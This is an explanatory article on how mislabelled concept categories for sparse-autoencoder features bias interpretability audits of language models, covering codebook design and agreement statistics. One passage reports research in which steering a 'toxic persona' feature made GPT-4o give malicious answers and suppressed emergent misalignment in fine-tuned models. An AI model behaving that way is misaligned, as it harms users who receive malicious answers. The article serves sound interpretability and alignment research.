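# Misclassified Concept Labels in Interpretability Audits: How They Bias Causal Claims and How to Correct Them

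## What a concept-level interpretability audit measures

A concept-level interpretability audit studies a language model's internal workings in terms of human concepts. The auditor sorts thousands of small components of the model's internal activity into categories such as honesty or writing style, then intervenes on one category at a time to see how the model's behaviour changes. The result is a causal claim such as "this model relies more on style than on honesty". *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) reached roughly this conclusion about preference training in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

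Concept-level interpretability audits are part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Sorting thousands of components by concept would take too long by hand, so a second language model usually does it and mislabels some of them. The harm from these errors depends on the step at which they enter the audit and on what the auditor wants to conclude.

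### From the model to the claim

One invented component, number 4127, is enough to show all the steps.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Auditors often work with the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that each part of the network reads from and adds its own output to. Suppose the model is processing a film review that begins "To be honest, the second half drags". At some middle layer, the token "honest" has a list of activations $x$.

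These numbers are hard to interpret individually. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it uses a combination of neurons for each concept and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

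A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that takes this mixture apart. Its encoder turns $x$ into a far longer list $f$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the standard version, training minimises

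$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|f\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes the total size of the entries in $f$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Each entry $f_i$ has its own column $d_i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is a direction in the space of activations. A feature is an entry together with its direction. Entry 4127 is 6 on the token "honest" in the review and zero on most other tokens.

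Researchers disagree about how much the word "feature" should imply. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses it for a unit of the SAE, whether or not that unit matches a human concept. An audit needs the looser definition, because calling a unit a feature in the stricter sense already assumes much of what the audit is meant to show.

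The next step is to write an explanation, a short text describing what the feature responds to. A language model receives passages on which feature 4127 is strongly active ("Honestly, just buy the cheaper one", "To be frank, I expected more") and writes "expressions of honesty or candour". A common check is to have a model predict from the explanation alone where the feature will be active in other text, then correlate the predictions with the real activations. Ronge and colleagues point out that such explanations are based only on activations, not on how the feature influences the model's behaviour. Explanations also contain errors, and in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call a feature description a hypothesis.

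The labeller, also a language model, then assigns the feature to a category. Given the description "expressions of honesty or candour", it chooses "alignment", where this auditor has put honesty, ethics and safety. A human coder with the original passages might well choose "style", because "to be honest" in a film review is a conversational habit that has little to do with whether anyone is telling the truth. The rest of this example assumes the human coder is right.

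Researchers often use language models to label features. To find side effects of fine-tuning, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, had a language model describe each feature, then mapped the descriptions to categories of one or two words, such as "religion". Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini sort feature descriptions into named groups, which become the nodes in a diagram of how a model computed one output. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, tried using a language model's annotations to pick out safety-related features. The training data they selected this way led to a lower combined score for safety and usability than data they selected by how often features were active (74.4 against 82.3 on one base model, 85.9 against 87.1 on another).

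After the sorting comes the intervention. Ablation switches a feature off. For feature 4127 on the token "honest", that means subtracting six times its direction from the activations and letting the rest of the model run:

$$x' = x - f_i d_i$$

If the auditor replaces $x$ with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction and removes the feature from that, the change in output reflects both the reconstruction error and the feature's removal. Subtracting the feature from the original $x$, as in the formula, avoids this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) also avoids it, by running the reconstruction with and without the feature and taking the difference between the two outputs.

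Steering instead adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, $x' = x + \lambda d_i$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and sign. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) steered OpenAI's GPT-4o with a feature they named "toxic persona". Positive steering made the ordinary model give malicious answers, and negative steering suppressed such answers in versions that fine-tuning had made misaligned.

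A category audit applies the intervention to every feature under a label and records an outcome, such as a benchmark score or the training loss. ("Ablation" can mean different things in different audits. Ferrao and colleagues trained an adapter, a small add-on network that steers features so that the model favours preferred answers. To ablate a category, they switched off the adapter's adjustments to its features but left the features' own activity alone.) Suppose ablating the alignment features, including feature 4127, raises the loss a little, and ablating the style features raises it a lot. The auditor then writes that the model relies more on style than on honesty.

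Software measures the activations, the entries of $f$, the reconstruction error and the change in behaviour directly from the model. The rest of the chain consists of assumptions until someone checks them: that the SAE's units are sensible ones to count, that the explanation fits the feature, that the label fits too, and that the features under a label together represent the concept it names. An auditor can test an explanation on fresh text and check a label against a human coder's judgement. The published conclusion depends most on the last assumption, which has no single test. The ablation itself would not reveal that feature 4127 is under the wrong label.

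### Counting the label errors

To find out how often the labeller errs, human coders assign categories to a sample of features without seeing its labels. Features with both a label and a human code form the validation sample, and the table that crosses the two is the confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 100 features, with every category except alignment merged into "other":

| | Human code: alignment | Human code: other | Total |
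|---|---|---|---|
| Label: alignment | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Label: other | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Feature 4127 is one of the ten in the top row that the labeller called alignment and the human coder did not. Four rates describe the table:

| Rate | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the features labelled alignment, the share with the human code alignment | 15/25 = 60% |
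| Recall | Of the features with the human code alignment, the share that the labeller found | 15/20 = 75% |
| Specificity | Of the features with the human code other, the share that the labeller also called other | 70/80 = 87.5% |
| Negative predictive value | Of the features labelled other, the share with the human code other | 70/75 = 93.3% |

The labeller and the human agree on 85 of 100 features, only 5 more than the 80 they would agree on if the labeller called every feature "other".

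In an ablation, precision of 60% means that ten of the 25 features the auditor labels as alignment and switches off are something else. Recall of 75% means that five real alignment features stay on. The negative predictive value matters when the auditor compares alignment features with the rest, because the comparison group then includes the five missed ones.

Precision also depends on how common the category is. Suppose the same labeller, with the same recall and specificity, is applied to 8,000 features, of which only 400 actually concern alignment. It correctly identifies 300 of them, but also wrongly includes 12.5% of the other 7,600, or 950 features. Precision falls from 60% to 24%. A validation sample with an artificially high share of alignment features would therefore greatly overstate precision on the full set. This calculation also assumes that recall and specificity carry over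 from the sample, which they may not if the remaining features are harder to classify. And all four rates are calculated as if the human codes were correct, but human coders also make mistakes.

### An effect of a set and an effect of a concept

Suppose the auditor ablates the 25 features labelled "alignment" and the loss rises by 0.10. The auditor can easily conflate three questions: whether ablating this set changes behaviour, whether the features match their label, and whether the named concept therefore causes the behaviour.

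A wrong label does not change the measured effect of ablating a set of features. The set is a list of 25 index numbers, and ablating it on the same inputs gives 0.10 whether it is named "alignment", "style" or "batch 7". The result can still mislead the auditor for other reasons, such as general damage, because a large enough disturbance in any direction will hurt a model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, controlled for this on a small Qwen model. They compared suppressing three features at once with pushing the activations in random directions that distorted them equally. Text with placeholders where the content should be appeared in 7 of 72 completions with the features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with the random pushes. The choice of features therefore mattered, and the size of the push did not explain the result.

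In the same experiment, suppressing any one of the three features at that strength left recipes and repair instructions intact, while suppressing all three removed their content. So the effect of suppressing a set of features can't always be divided among its members. The effect also depends on the inputs tested. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an ablation shows only that a feature is necessary under the tested conditions, because another feature might compensate on different text. Hoang and colleagues removed single features in many contexts and found that few of them had the same effect on the output each time.

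The confusion matrix is the evidence for whether the set's label is accurate, and it indicates that 60% of the set is alignment. The 0.10 has no bearing on the label's accuracy.

The claim about the concept depends on both answers, and label error affects it most. The ablation raises loss by 0.10 whether the whole rise comes from the 15 real alignment features or from the ten misfiled ones, which include verbal tics like feature 4127. "Honesty matters to this model" would be a fair reading in the first case and false in the second. The auditor cannot tell which case holds without testing parts of the set separately, for instance by ablating the 15 and then the ten.

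Even if every label were correct, an edit could change a model's output through a route that the unedited model does not use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model, built on an argument that Makelov and colleagues made in 2024. The model has three internal numbers $(p, q, r)$ and its output is $q + r$. Input A produces $(2, 0, 1)$, so the output is 1. Input B produces $(0, 0, 0)$, so the output is 0. In normal operation, $q$ stays at 0 and $p$ does not affect the output, so only $r$ changes it. Transferring A's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ into B changes B's internal numbers to $(1, 1, 0)$ and its output to 1, the same as A's. The direction passes both of the obvious checks, because it distinguishes the two inputs and editing it changes the output. But the edit changed the output through $q$ and left $r$ at 0.

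A label can also misdescribe how a feature affects a model's output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a feature in a Gemma 2 model that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activated it most strongly. At one steering strength, the model stopped writing disclaimers and produced coherent text in a collective "we" voice. Steering had a real effect, but the label was too narrow for whatever the direction controls. A feature can also capture only part of a concept. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures that represent refusal.

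A better test of the concept uses an outcome that its name predicts. Ronge and colleagues adopt a two-part criterion from Freiesleben: the part of the model must be active when the concept is present in the input, and manipulating it must change the role that concept plays in the output. Patel and colleagues come close to meeting this criterion. For prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they looked for a group of features representing the intermediate step (here, Texas) and found one in 97 of 100 prompts. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. A general training loss is a much less specific outcome, since a rise of 0.10 looks the same whichever concept is responsible. Authors seldom state the assumptions needed for such a measurement to support a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, reviewed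 ten interpretability papers and found no section on these assumptions in any of them.

The effect of a wrong label also depends on when the label is assigned. Wang and colleagues started from 2.1 million features, kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, narrowed those to ten by steering, and only then interpreted what the ten represented. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise group model components by their measured links to inputs and outputs before a language model describes each group. In these designs, a wrong label misdescribes an effect that the researchers have already measured. In a category audit, the auditor uses the labels to choose which features to switch off, so a wrong label changes both the measured effect and its meaning.

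## Writing the codebook for feature categories

Since the ablation depends on the labels, the written definition of each category is part of the experiment. A codebook contains these definitions and the rules for doubtful cases. Researchers who sort interviews, news reports or videos into categories have used codebooks for decades, and most of their practice carries over to features. In their audit of Gemma 2, Ferrao and colleagues used two prompts as the codebook, and the categories in those prompts differ from the "style" and "honesty" categories in their conclusion.

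### What an entry contains

A category needs a definition as well as a name, because people attach different meanings to the same word. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest" in two databases of political events. The Crowd Counting Consortium includes rallies in support of a person or cause, but CAMEO excludes them. "Honesty" is at least as ambiguous, since it could cover statements about lying, a model's admission that it doesn't know something, or any sentence containing the word "honest".

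In 1998, MacQueen and colleagues proposed a standard codebook entry for team-based qualitative research. It includes a name, a short definition, a full definition, rules for when to use the category and when not to, and examples. The most useful examples are a typical member, a borderline member, and a near miss that falls just outside the category.

Halterman and Keith use a similar format for codebooks that both people and language models can read. Their entry for "riot", from a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, first defines it in one sentence as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single informal crowd that turns violent. Under a clarification, neither group can be a state force, and another note classifies a clash between students and police as a "violent political demonstration" instead. Most of the entry is about telling riots apart from such demonstrations, which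 is where coders are most likely to disagree.

Many published studies don't provide a detailed codebook. *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* (Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 200 articles in four psychology journals that used human coding. Only 36% included a coding manual, and only 23% included one with enough detail. The articles typically reported the category names and an agreement score, so readers can't tell what the coders agreed on.

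### From a draft to a final test

The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* describes the usual way to improve a draft. A second coder codes the same material, and the researchers calculate agreement, inspect the disagreements, and revise the scheme until agreement is adequate. Two people might separately code a pilot sample of 50 features and then discuss any they coded differently. Some differences will be slips, but others will reveal a missing rule, as when one coder puts feature 4127 ("to be honest" in a film review) under honesty and the other puts it under style. The auditor could then add a rule that conversational habits go under style even when they contain the word "honest".

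The final test needs features that nobody used in writing the rules, because coders who discussed the pilot features will remember the decisions. Using new features does not help much if the auditor keeps drawing samples until the agreement score is high enough. Conry-Murray and colleagues showed with simulated data that repeated testing can inflate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the sample size and required score in advance and reporting every attempt.

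At least one human coder in the final test should be an outsider who works only from the written codebook, as the labeller does. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* distinguishes agreement within the team that wrote the codebook from agreement that outsiders could reproduce, and warns that statistics on the team's own agreement can give an illusion of rigour. Team members share an understanding that isn't written in the codebook, so the labeller doesn't have it.

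O'Connor and Joffe note in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) that some qualitative researchers consider agreement tests inappropriate or unnecessary given the goals of qualitative analysis. This objection is reasonable when a study's value lies in one researcher's close reading, but it has little force for an audit, which counts features and compares averages.

### Choices specific to features

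An interview coder reads the interview, but a feature coder could read the feature's explanation, look at the passages on which the feature is most active, or look at how steering the feature changes the model's output.

Ferrao and colleagues gave the labeller and the human coder the same explanations, so comparing their codes tests whether a model and a person understand a short text in the same way. With feature 4127, a person who saw only the explanation would probably choose alignment, as the labeller did, and their agreement would count as a success. Coding from explanations does have the advantage of separating the labeller's mistakes from errors in the explanation. To measure both, an auditor can have coders record a category from the explanation, then read the passages and code again.

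Using a feature's effects on output to assign its category is circular, although the approach is appealing because effects are closer to the causal claim. If coders put a feature under style because steering it visibly changes the formatting, the style category will fill up with features that have visible effects. A later finding that style features have large effects would then result partly from how the features were sorted. Coders can record effects separately, after choosing the category.

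The auditor also has to decide whether a feature can belong to more than one category. Ferrao and colleagues asked separate yes-or-no questions about alignment and style, so the labeller never had to choose between them. In preliminary experiments, Halterman and Keith asked about one category at a time and found no gain in accuracy. They suspect that a model needs to be shown the neighbouring categories. Without an entry for killings by drone, for example, it might classify a drone strike as an assassination. With separate questions, a feature can also get both labels, and the auditor would then switch it off in both ablations. The published feature counts for the Gemma 2 audit imply that the smaller model had no shared features and the larger one had only two. In an audit with more overlap, coders could record every category that fits and mark the main one.

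Some features fit no category well. A feature may respond to two unrelated things, or its passages may have nothing obvious in common. These cases deserve separate codes, "mixed" and "cannot tell", because a mixed feature may still contribute to the category's effect, while "cannot tell" means the evidence is too weak to judge. Ferrao and colleagues gave the labeller only two answers, so features it could not interpret most likely went into the "not" group with those that clearly did not belong.

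These extra codes can make agreement look better than it is. Conry-Murray and colleagues found that adding a category for missing data can inflate kappa, presumably because coders easily agree on which entries are blank. If many features have no explanation, the auditor should also report agreement excluding those features.

### The two prompts in the Gemma 2 audit

Each of the two prompts has a general definition, a list of ten kinds of feature that belong in the category and a list of five that do not. Ferrao and colleagues published both prompts in full, while most of the psychologists published less. But the prompts have no worked examples that give the right answer and the reason for it, and no rules for doubtful cases. Both lists of what belongs are also open-ended, since they use the phrase "not limited to".

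The alignment category is very broad. One of its ten items covers honesty, deception, and covert actions. The other nine include violence, political and racial bias, self-awareness, refusals, and complex planning "even if not inherently harmful". By these rules, a feature for battle reports and a feature for project schedules could both count as alignment. The labeller put 11,143 features in this category for the smaller model, about one in six of the SAE's features.

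A broad alignment category can hide a strong effect of honesty even if every label is correct. Suppose the category has 1,000 features, 50 of which concern honesty. Suppose also that ablating each honesty feature raises the loss by 0.001, ablating the others has no effect on it, and the effects add up. The total rise is then 0.05, or 0.00005 per feature. If ablating each style feature raises the loss by 0.0002, the style category looks four times as important as alignment, even though each honesty feature has five times the effect of a style feature. The confusion matrix would not reveal this, because it only measures whether features belong to the category as defined.

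The audit's results therefore support a claim about a broad group of alignment-related features. To support a claim about honesty, the codebook would need honesty as its own category, and the validation sample would need enough features in that category to check it.

The style category has a different problem in that it mostly covers formatting. The prompt's possible answers are "formatting-related" and "not-formatting-related", and most of the ten items concern punctuation, spacing, lists, code layout and similar matters. Only one, on markers of formal or informal language, is clearly about how a writer sounds. Ferrao and colleagues still write about "style" in their conclusion. A reader who learns that a model favours style over honesty may well think of flattery or a confident tone, but flattery is on the alignment list.

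The prompts also contain contradictions. Capitalisation counts as formatting, and proper nouns are given as an example, but names count as content. One of the ten features that the adapter amplified most in the larger model is described as "Proper nouns (names, locations)", and the prompt supports labelling it as either formatting or content. Mathematical notation is similarly unclear, because symbols count as formatting but subjects such as science do not. Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter with all the style features masked out, and they list a feature for statistical and mathematical notation as the most strongly steered one in the smaller model. The labeller cannot have called that feature formatting, or the mask would have removed it.

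### A rewritten entry, applied to doubtful features

Here is one way to turn the style definition into a full entry, under the narrower name "formatting", for a codebook that also has entries for tone, notation, subject matter and technical tokens.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Formatting |
| Short definition | The feature responds to how a text is laid out or punctuated, whatever the text is about. |
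| Full definition | The feature is active on punctuation, spacing, markup or capital letters that a writer could change without changing what the text says. The passages cover several subjects and share the same visible pattern. |
| Include | Punctuation in prose; list markers; headings; bold or italic markup; line breaks and indentation; capital letters on words of any kind. |
| Exclude | Formal or informal wording (use tone). Operators in formulas or programs (use notation). Vocabulary of one field, even if its documents have a distinctive layout (use subject matter). Tokens that software inserts and no writer typed (use technical). |
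| Typical example | Active on the marker that opens each list item, in recipes, meeting notes and software manuals. |
| Borderline, included | Active on words in capitals, including names, warnings and headlines. |
| Near miss, excluded | Active on the names of people and cities, but not on other capitalised words. |
| Doubtful cases | Use "mixed" if the passages show two clear patterns that belong to different categories, and "cannot tell" if they show none. |

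"Document start indicators" is among the features that the adapter amplified most in the smaller Gemma 2 model. With the original prompt, a labeller could reasonably call it formatting, because the list includes headings, titles and section markers. But elsewhere Ferrao and colleagues describe the same feature as "Document start (bos) indicators". "Bos" means "beginning of sequence", a special token that software puts in front of a text before the model processes it. The feature is technical under the new entry if it is active only on that token, and "mixed" if it is also active on titles and opening headings. Coders can't tell which applies from the explanation, so they have to look at the passages.

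"Legal terminology" is harder to code because the evidence conflicts. Its description suggests subject matter, as does a second description in the same paper, "Legal proceedings and evidence terms". Both the original prompt and the new entry exclude it from formatting. Yet Ferrao and colleagues call it part of a "formatting mask", because the adapter amplified it strongly for questions about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music of the 1920s. None of those questions concerns law, so they reasonably suspect that the feature does something other than add legal content. Steering this feature alone would test that hypothesis. Until then, the coder should record "subject matter" and note the suspected effect separately. If the passages proved to be mainly numbered clauses and section signs from many kinds of document, the category itself would change to formatting.

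The new entry also determines how to classify a feature labelled "Proper nouns (names, locations)". The feature is subject matter if it is active only on names, and formatting if it is active on capitalised words in general.

### Whether a language model follows the codebook

A careful codebook entry doesn't help if the labeller relies on the category's name instead. Halterman and Keith tested for this in four language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using datasets about violence in Pakistan, protests in the United States and party manifestos. Three of the models did well on basic checks, such as matching a definition copied from the codebook to its label. But all four changed some of their answers when the same entries appeared in a different order.

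The researchers ran harder tests on two of the models. In one, they added a note to a category saying it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both additions are present. Both models did poorly. They also did worse when the researchers replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1" and when they swapped the names between definitions, which indicates that the models relied partly on the names.

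Individual errors fit this pattern. One model assigned a manifesto sentence about education funding to a welfare category whose entry explicitly excluded education. It also labelled an event a "rally" because the text used that word, although the event was a "demonstration" under the codebook's definitions. In an experiment that removed parts of the codebook, the model scored higher with category names alone than with names and definitions.

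Better codebooks helped in some cases, and training on human-coded examples usually helped more. The scores below are for Mistral-7B. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Categories | F1, original codebook | F1, restructured codebook | F1, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| US protests | 8 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
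| Party manifestos | 142 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

For the protests, the score with the original codebook was 0.51, the same as always choosing the most common category. Training took many examples, almost 21,000 for the Pakistan data, though most of the improvement in training loss came from the first tenth of them. Few auditors will have even 2,000 human-coded features.

These models are small and old by late 2026, and Halterman and Keith expected newer ones to beat their scores quickly, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current labeller would do. The tests are still useful and easy to adapt. An auditor can replace "alignment-related" with "category A", keep the definition and label the features again. The labelling cost Ferrao and colleagues about $20, so a second run is affordable. If many features change category, the labels depend partly on the name. In the Gemma 2 style prompt,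 formal and informal language is probably the item most at risk of being mislabelled, because few people would call it formatting.

### Coders who see the model's suggestion

Language models can also assist human coders, but this creates a different risk. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, studied whether models infer connections that the information does not support. They sorted SAE features from three open models into categories such as "positive behaviors" and "causal reasoning", then measured how activity in each category changed when the prompt included a warning against unsupported conclusions.

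Their coding procedure was more careful in some respects than the Gemma 2 audit's. Coders saw the tokens that activated each feature most strongly, with examples of surrounding text. They had written guidelines to interpret tokens in context and choose the category that best captured the feature's main function. If several categories fit, they chose the dominant one, and if the evidence supported no single interpretation, they used "Uncategorized". Two experts coded independently and agreed on 84.2% of features (kappa = 0.79), and a third settled the disagreements.

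But each category definition was only one line long. "Financial performance" covers indicators of financial health, and "positive indicators" covers positive performance signals, so a feature for rising profits fits both. The instruction to choose the dominant category does not help a coder decide which one is dominant. This choice matters because Mai and colleagues draw conclusions from the ratio of positive to negative activity.

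The agreement score is also hard to interpret because both experts could see the categories GPT-4o had suggested for each feature, and they may have agreed because of those suggestions. Suppose they would have agreed on 70% of features without them. If both accepted the suggestion on 47% of features and agreed on 70% of the rest, their overall agreement would be $0.47 + 0.53 \times 0.70 = 0.84$, about what Mai and colleagues reported. There is no evidence that the experts deferred this much, but the published score is consistent with it.

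In a validation sample, this deference would make the labeller look more accurate than it is. In the invented confusion matrix for 100 features, precision was 60%. If the coder had seen the labels and accepted five of the ten wrong ones, measured precision would have been 80%. Ferrao and colleagues avoided this by hiding the labels from their human coder. But they used only one coder, an author of the paper, so their data cannot show how often two people would disagree about the same feature.

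Suggestions can still save time on features outside the validation sample, and an auditor can measure their influence there. The auditor can have each coder record a category before seeing the suggestion, then count how often coders switch to the suggested category. Alternatively, the auditor can show suggestions for a random half of the features and hide them for the rest. If two coders agree much more often on the half with suggestions, the difference estimates how much of their agreement came from the model.

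## Measuring agreement between human coders and the model

When the coders have finished, the auditor has to put a number on how well their codes match the labeller's. Several statistics do this, and their values for the same table can differ widely. The confusion matrices from the Gemma 2 audit make good test cases. For each category in each model, the labeller and one of the authors separately classified 300 feature explanations. ("2B" and "9B" are the smaller and larger models, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters.)

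| Matrix | Both yes ($a$) | Only labeller yes ($b$) | Only coder yes ($c$) | Both no ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B alignment | 27 | 22 | 24 | 227 |
| 2B style | 69 | 5 | 25 | 201 |
| 9B alignment | 27 | 24 | 11 | 238 |
| 9B style | 23 | 5 | 44 | 228 |

### Five coefficients

Percent agreement is the share of features on which the two gave the same answer:

$$p_o = \frac{a + d}{n}$$

Observed agreement for 2B alignment is 254 out of 300 features, or 84.7%, but a labeller that answered "not alignment-related" every time would have matched the coder on 249, or 83%. Artstein and Poesio give a more extreme example in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008). If 95% of items belong to one category and two coders assign categories at random in those proportions, they will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

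Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could have achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the labeller and the coder each kept their own rate of saying yes but chose features independently. For 2B alignment, the labeller said yes to 49 of the 300 features (16.3%) and the coder to 51 (17.0%). By chance, both would say yes to 0.163 × 0.170 = 2.8% of features, and both would say no to 0.837 × 0.830 = 69.4%. Adding these gives $p_e = 0.722$, so

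$$\kappa = \frac{0.847 - 0.722}{1 - 0.722} \approx 0.45$$

The labeller and the coder therefore achieved a little under half of the agreement that was available beyond chance.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing codes. It can also weight some disagreements more than others, so that confusing tone with formatting counts for less than confusing tone with honesty. For two coders and a yes-no category, $D_o$ is $1 - p_o$. If $q$ is the share of yes answers among all $2n$ codes, then $D_e$ is $2q(1-q)$ with a small correction for sample size.

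Gwet's AC1, which dates from 2008, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For a yes-no category the estimate is $2q(1-q)$, and for $K$ categories with shares $q_k$ it is

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k q_k(1 - q_k)$$

Gwet's estimate of chance agreement becomes small when nearly all items fall into one category. Gwet reasons that coders guess only on difficult items, and that such a lopsided split suggests few items are difficult.

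The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of answers, with yes as 1 and no as 0:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}}$$

It equals kappa when the labeller and the coder say yes equally often. When their rates differ and agreement is better than chance, MCC is the higher of the two. Ferrao and colleagues reported MCC and percent agreement, and because they also published the counts, anyone can calculate the rest:

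| Matrix | Percent agreement | Kappa (95% interval) | Alpha | AC1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B alignment | 0.85 | 0.45 (0.30 to 0.59) | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 2B style | 0.90 | 0.75 (0.67 to 0.84) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 9B alignment | 0.88 | 0.54 (0.40 to 0.68) | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 9B style | 0.84 | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.56) | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The intervals are kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the approximation

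$$\mathrm{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1 - p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1 - p_o)}{n}}$$

These intervals treat $p_e$ as known exactly. A formula that includes the uncertainty in $p_e$ moves each endpoint inwards by at most about 0.02. The intervals reflect only the chance involved in sampling the 300 features and do not account for the coder's mistakes.

Kappa, alpha and MCC differ most in the 9B style row, where the labeller put only 28 features in the category and the coder put 67. Under alpha, that whole difference counts as disagreement, while under kappa part of it goes into $p_e$. MCC is higher still, so it is the most favourable of the three to a labeller that uses a category much less often than the coder does. AC1 is far above the others in three of the four rows, and it even ranks 9B alignment above 2B style.

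### Thresholds and where they come from

In a textbook on content analysis, Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace the 0.80 threshold to a comment in the textbook's 1980 edition, where Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.80.

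Landis and Koch proposed a verbal scale for kappa in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

None of the four Gemma 2 matrices reaches 0.80 on kappa or alpha. Only 2B style is above 0.667, and the lower end of its interval is almost exactly 0.667. On the verbal scale, 2B style is "substantial" and the other three are "moderate", though 9B style barely qualifies and its interval extends well into "fair". Ferrao and colleagues describe the agreement as "reliable" in the body of their paper, but in the appendix they follow the usual conventions more closely and call it "moderate" for every matrix except 2B style.

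Applying the 0.80 threshold to AC1 would be a mistake, because the threshold was proposed for alpha, and AC1 is much higher than alpha on the same data when some categories are much more common than others. An auditor who did this would pass two of the four matrices. If auditors chose the coefficient after seeing the results, almost any labeller could pass on at least one.

A more basic objection is that these thresholds are conventions. Artstein and Poesio say the agreement a study needs depends on its purpose. An audit that reports a twentyfold difference between two categories can usually tolerate more label error than one that reports a difference of 20%, so a kappa of 0.65 might be plenty for one audit and far too low for another. Still, fixing a threshold in advance has some value, because auditors then can't decide afterwards that whatever agreement they got was enough.

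### Rare categories

Kappa falls when a category is rare, even if the labeller is just as good at recognising its members. Feinstein and Cicchetti described the resulting combination of high percent agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990. Suppose a labeller finds 90% of a category's true members and correctly rejects 90% of everything else. Here is how it would do on 1,000 features if the category were common and if it were rare:

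| | Half of features are members | 5% of features are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members found | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Non-members wrongly included | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 90% | 32% |

The objection is fair if a reader takes kappa as a measure of the labeller's skill, because recall and specificity are the same in both columns. But precision falls when a category is rare, as in the earlier example of 8,000 features, and the low kappa is a useful warning of this, whereas AC1 rises. Auditors therefore shouldn't use kappa to compare labellers across categories of very different sizes, and they should report precision and recall next to it.

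Percent agreement can be high even when a model mislabels most cases of the rarer answer. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. Human experts had found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those two rates would agree with the experts on 91% of items, with a kappa of only 0.24.

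### Who is agreeing with whom

All the figures for the Gemma 2 audit measure agreement between the labeller and one person. Agreement between two people, or between two runs of the labeller, would support different conclusions.

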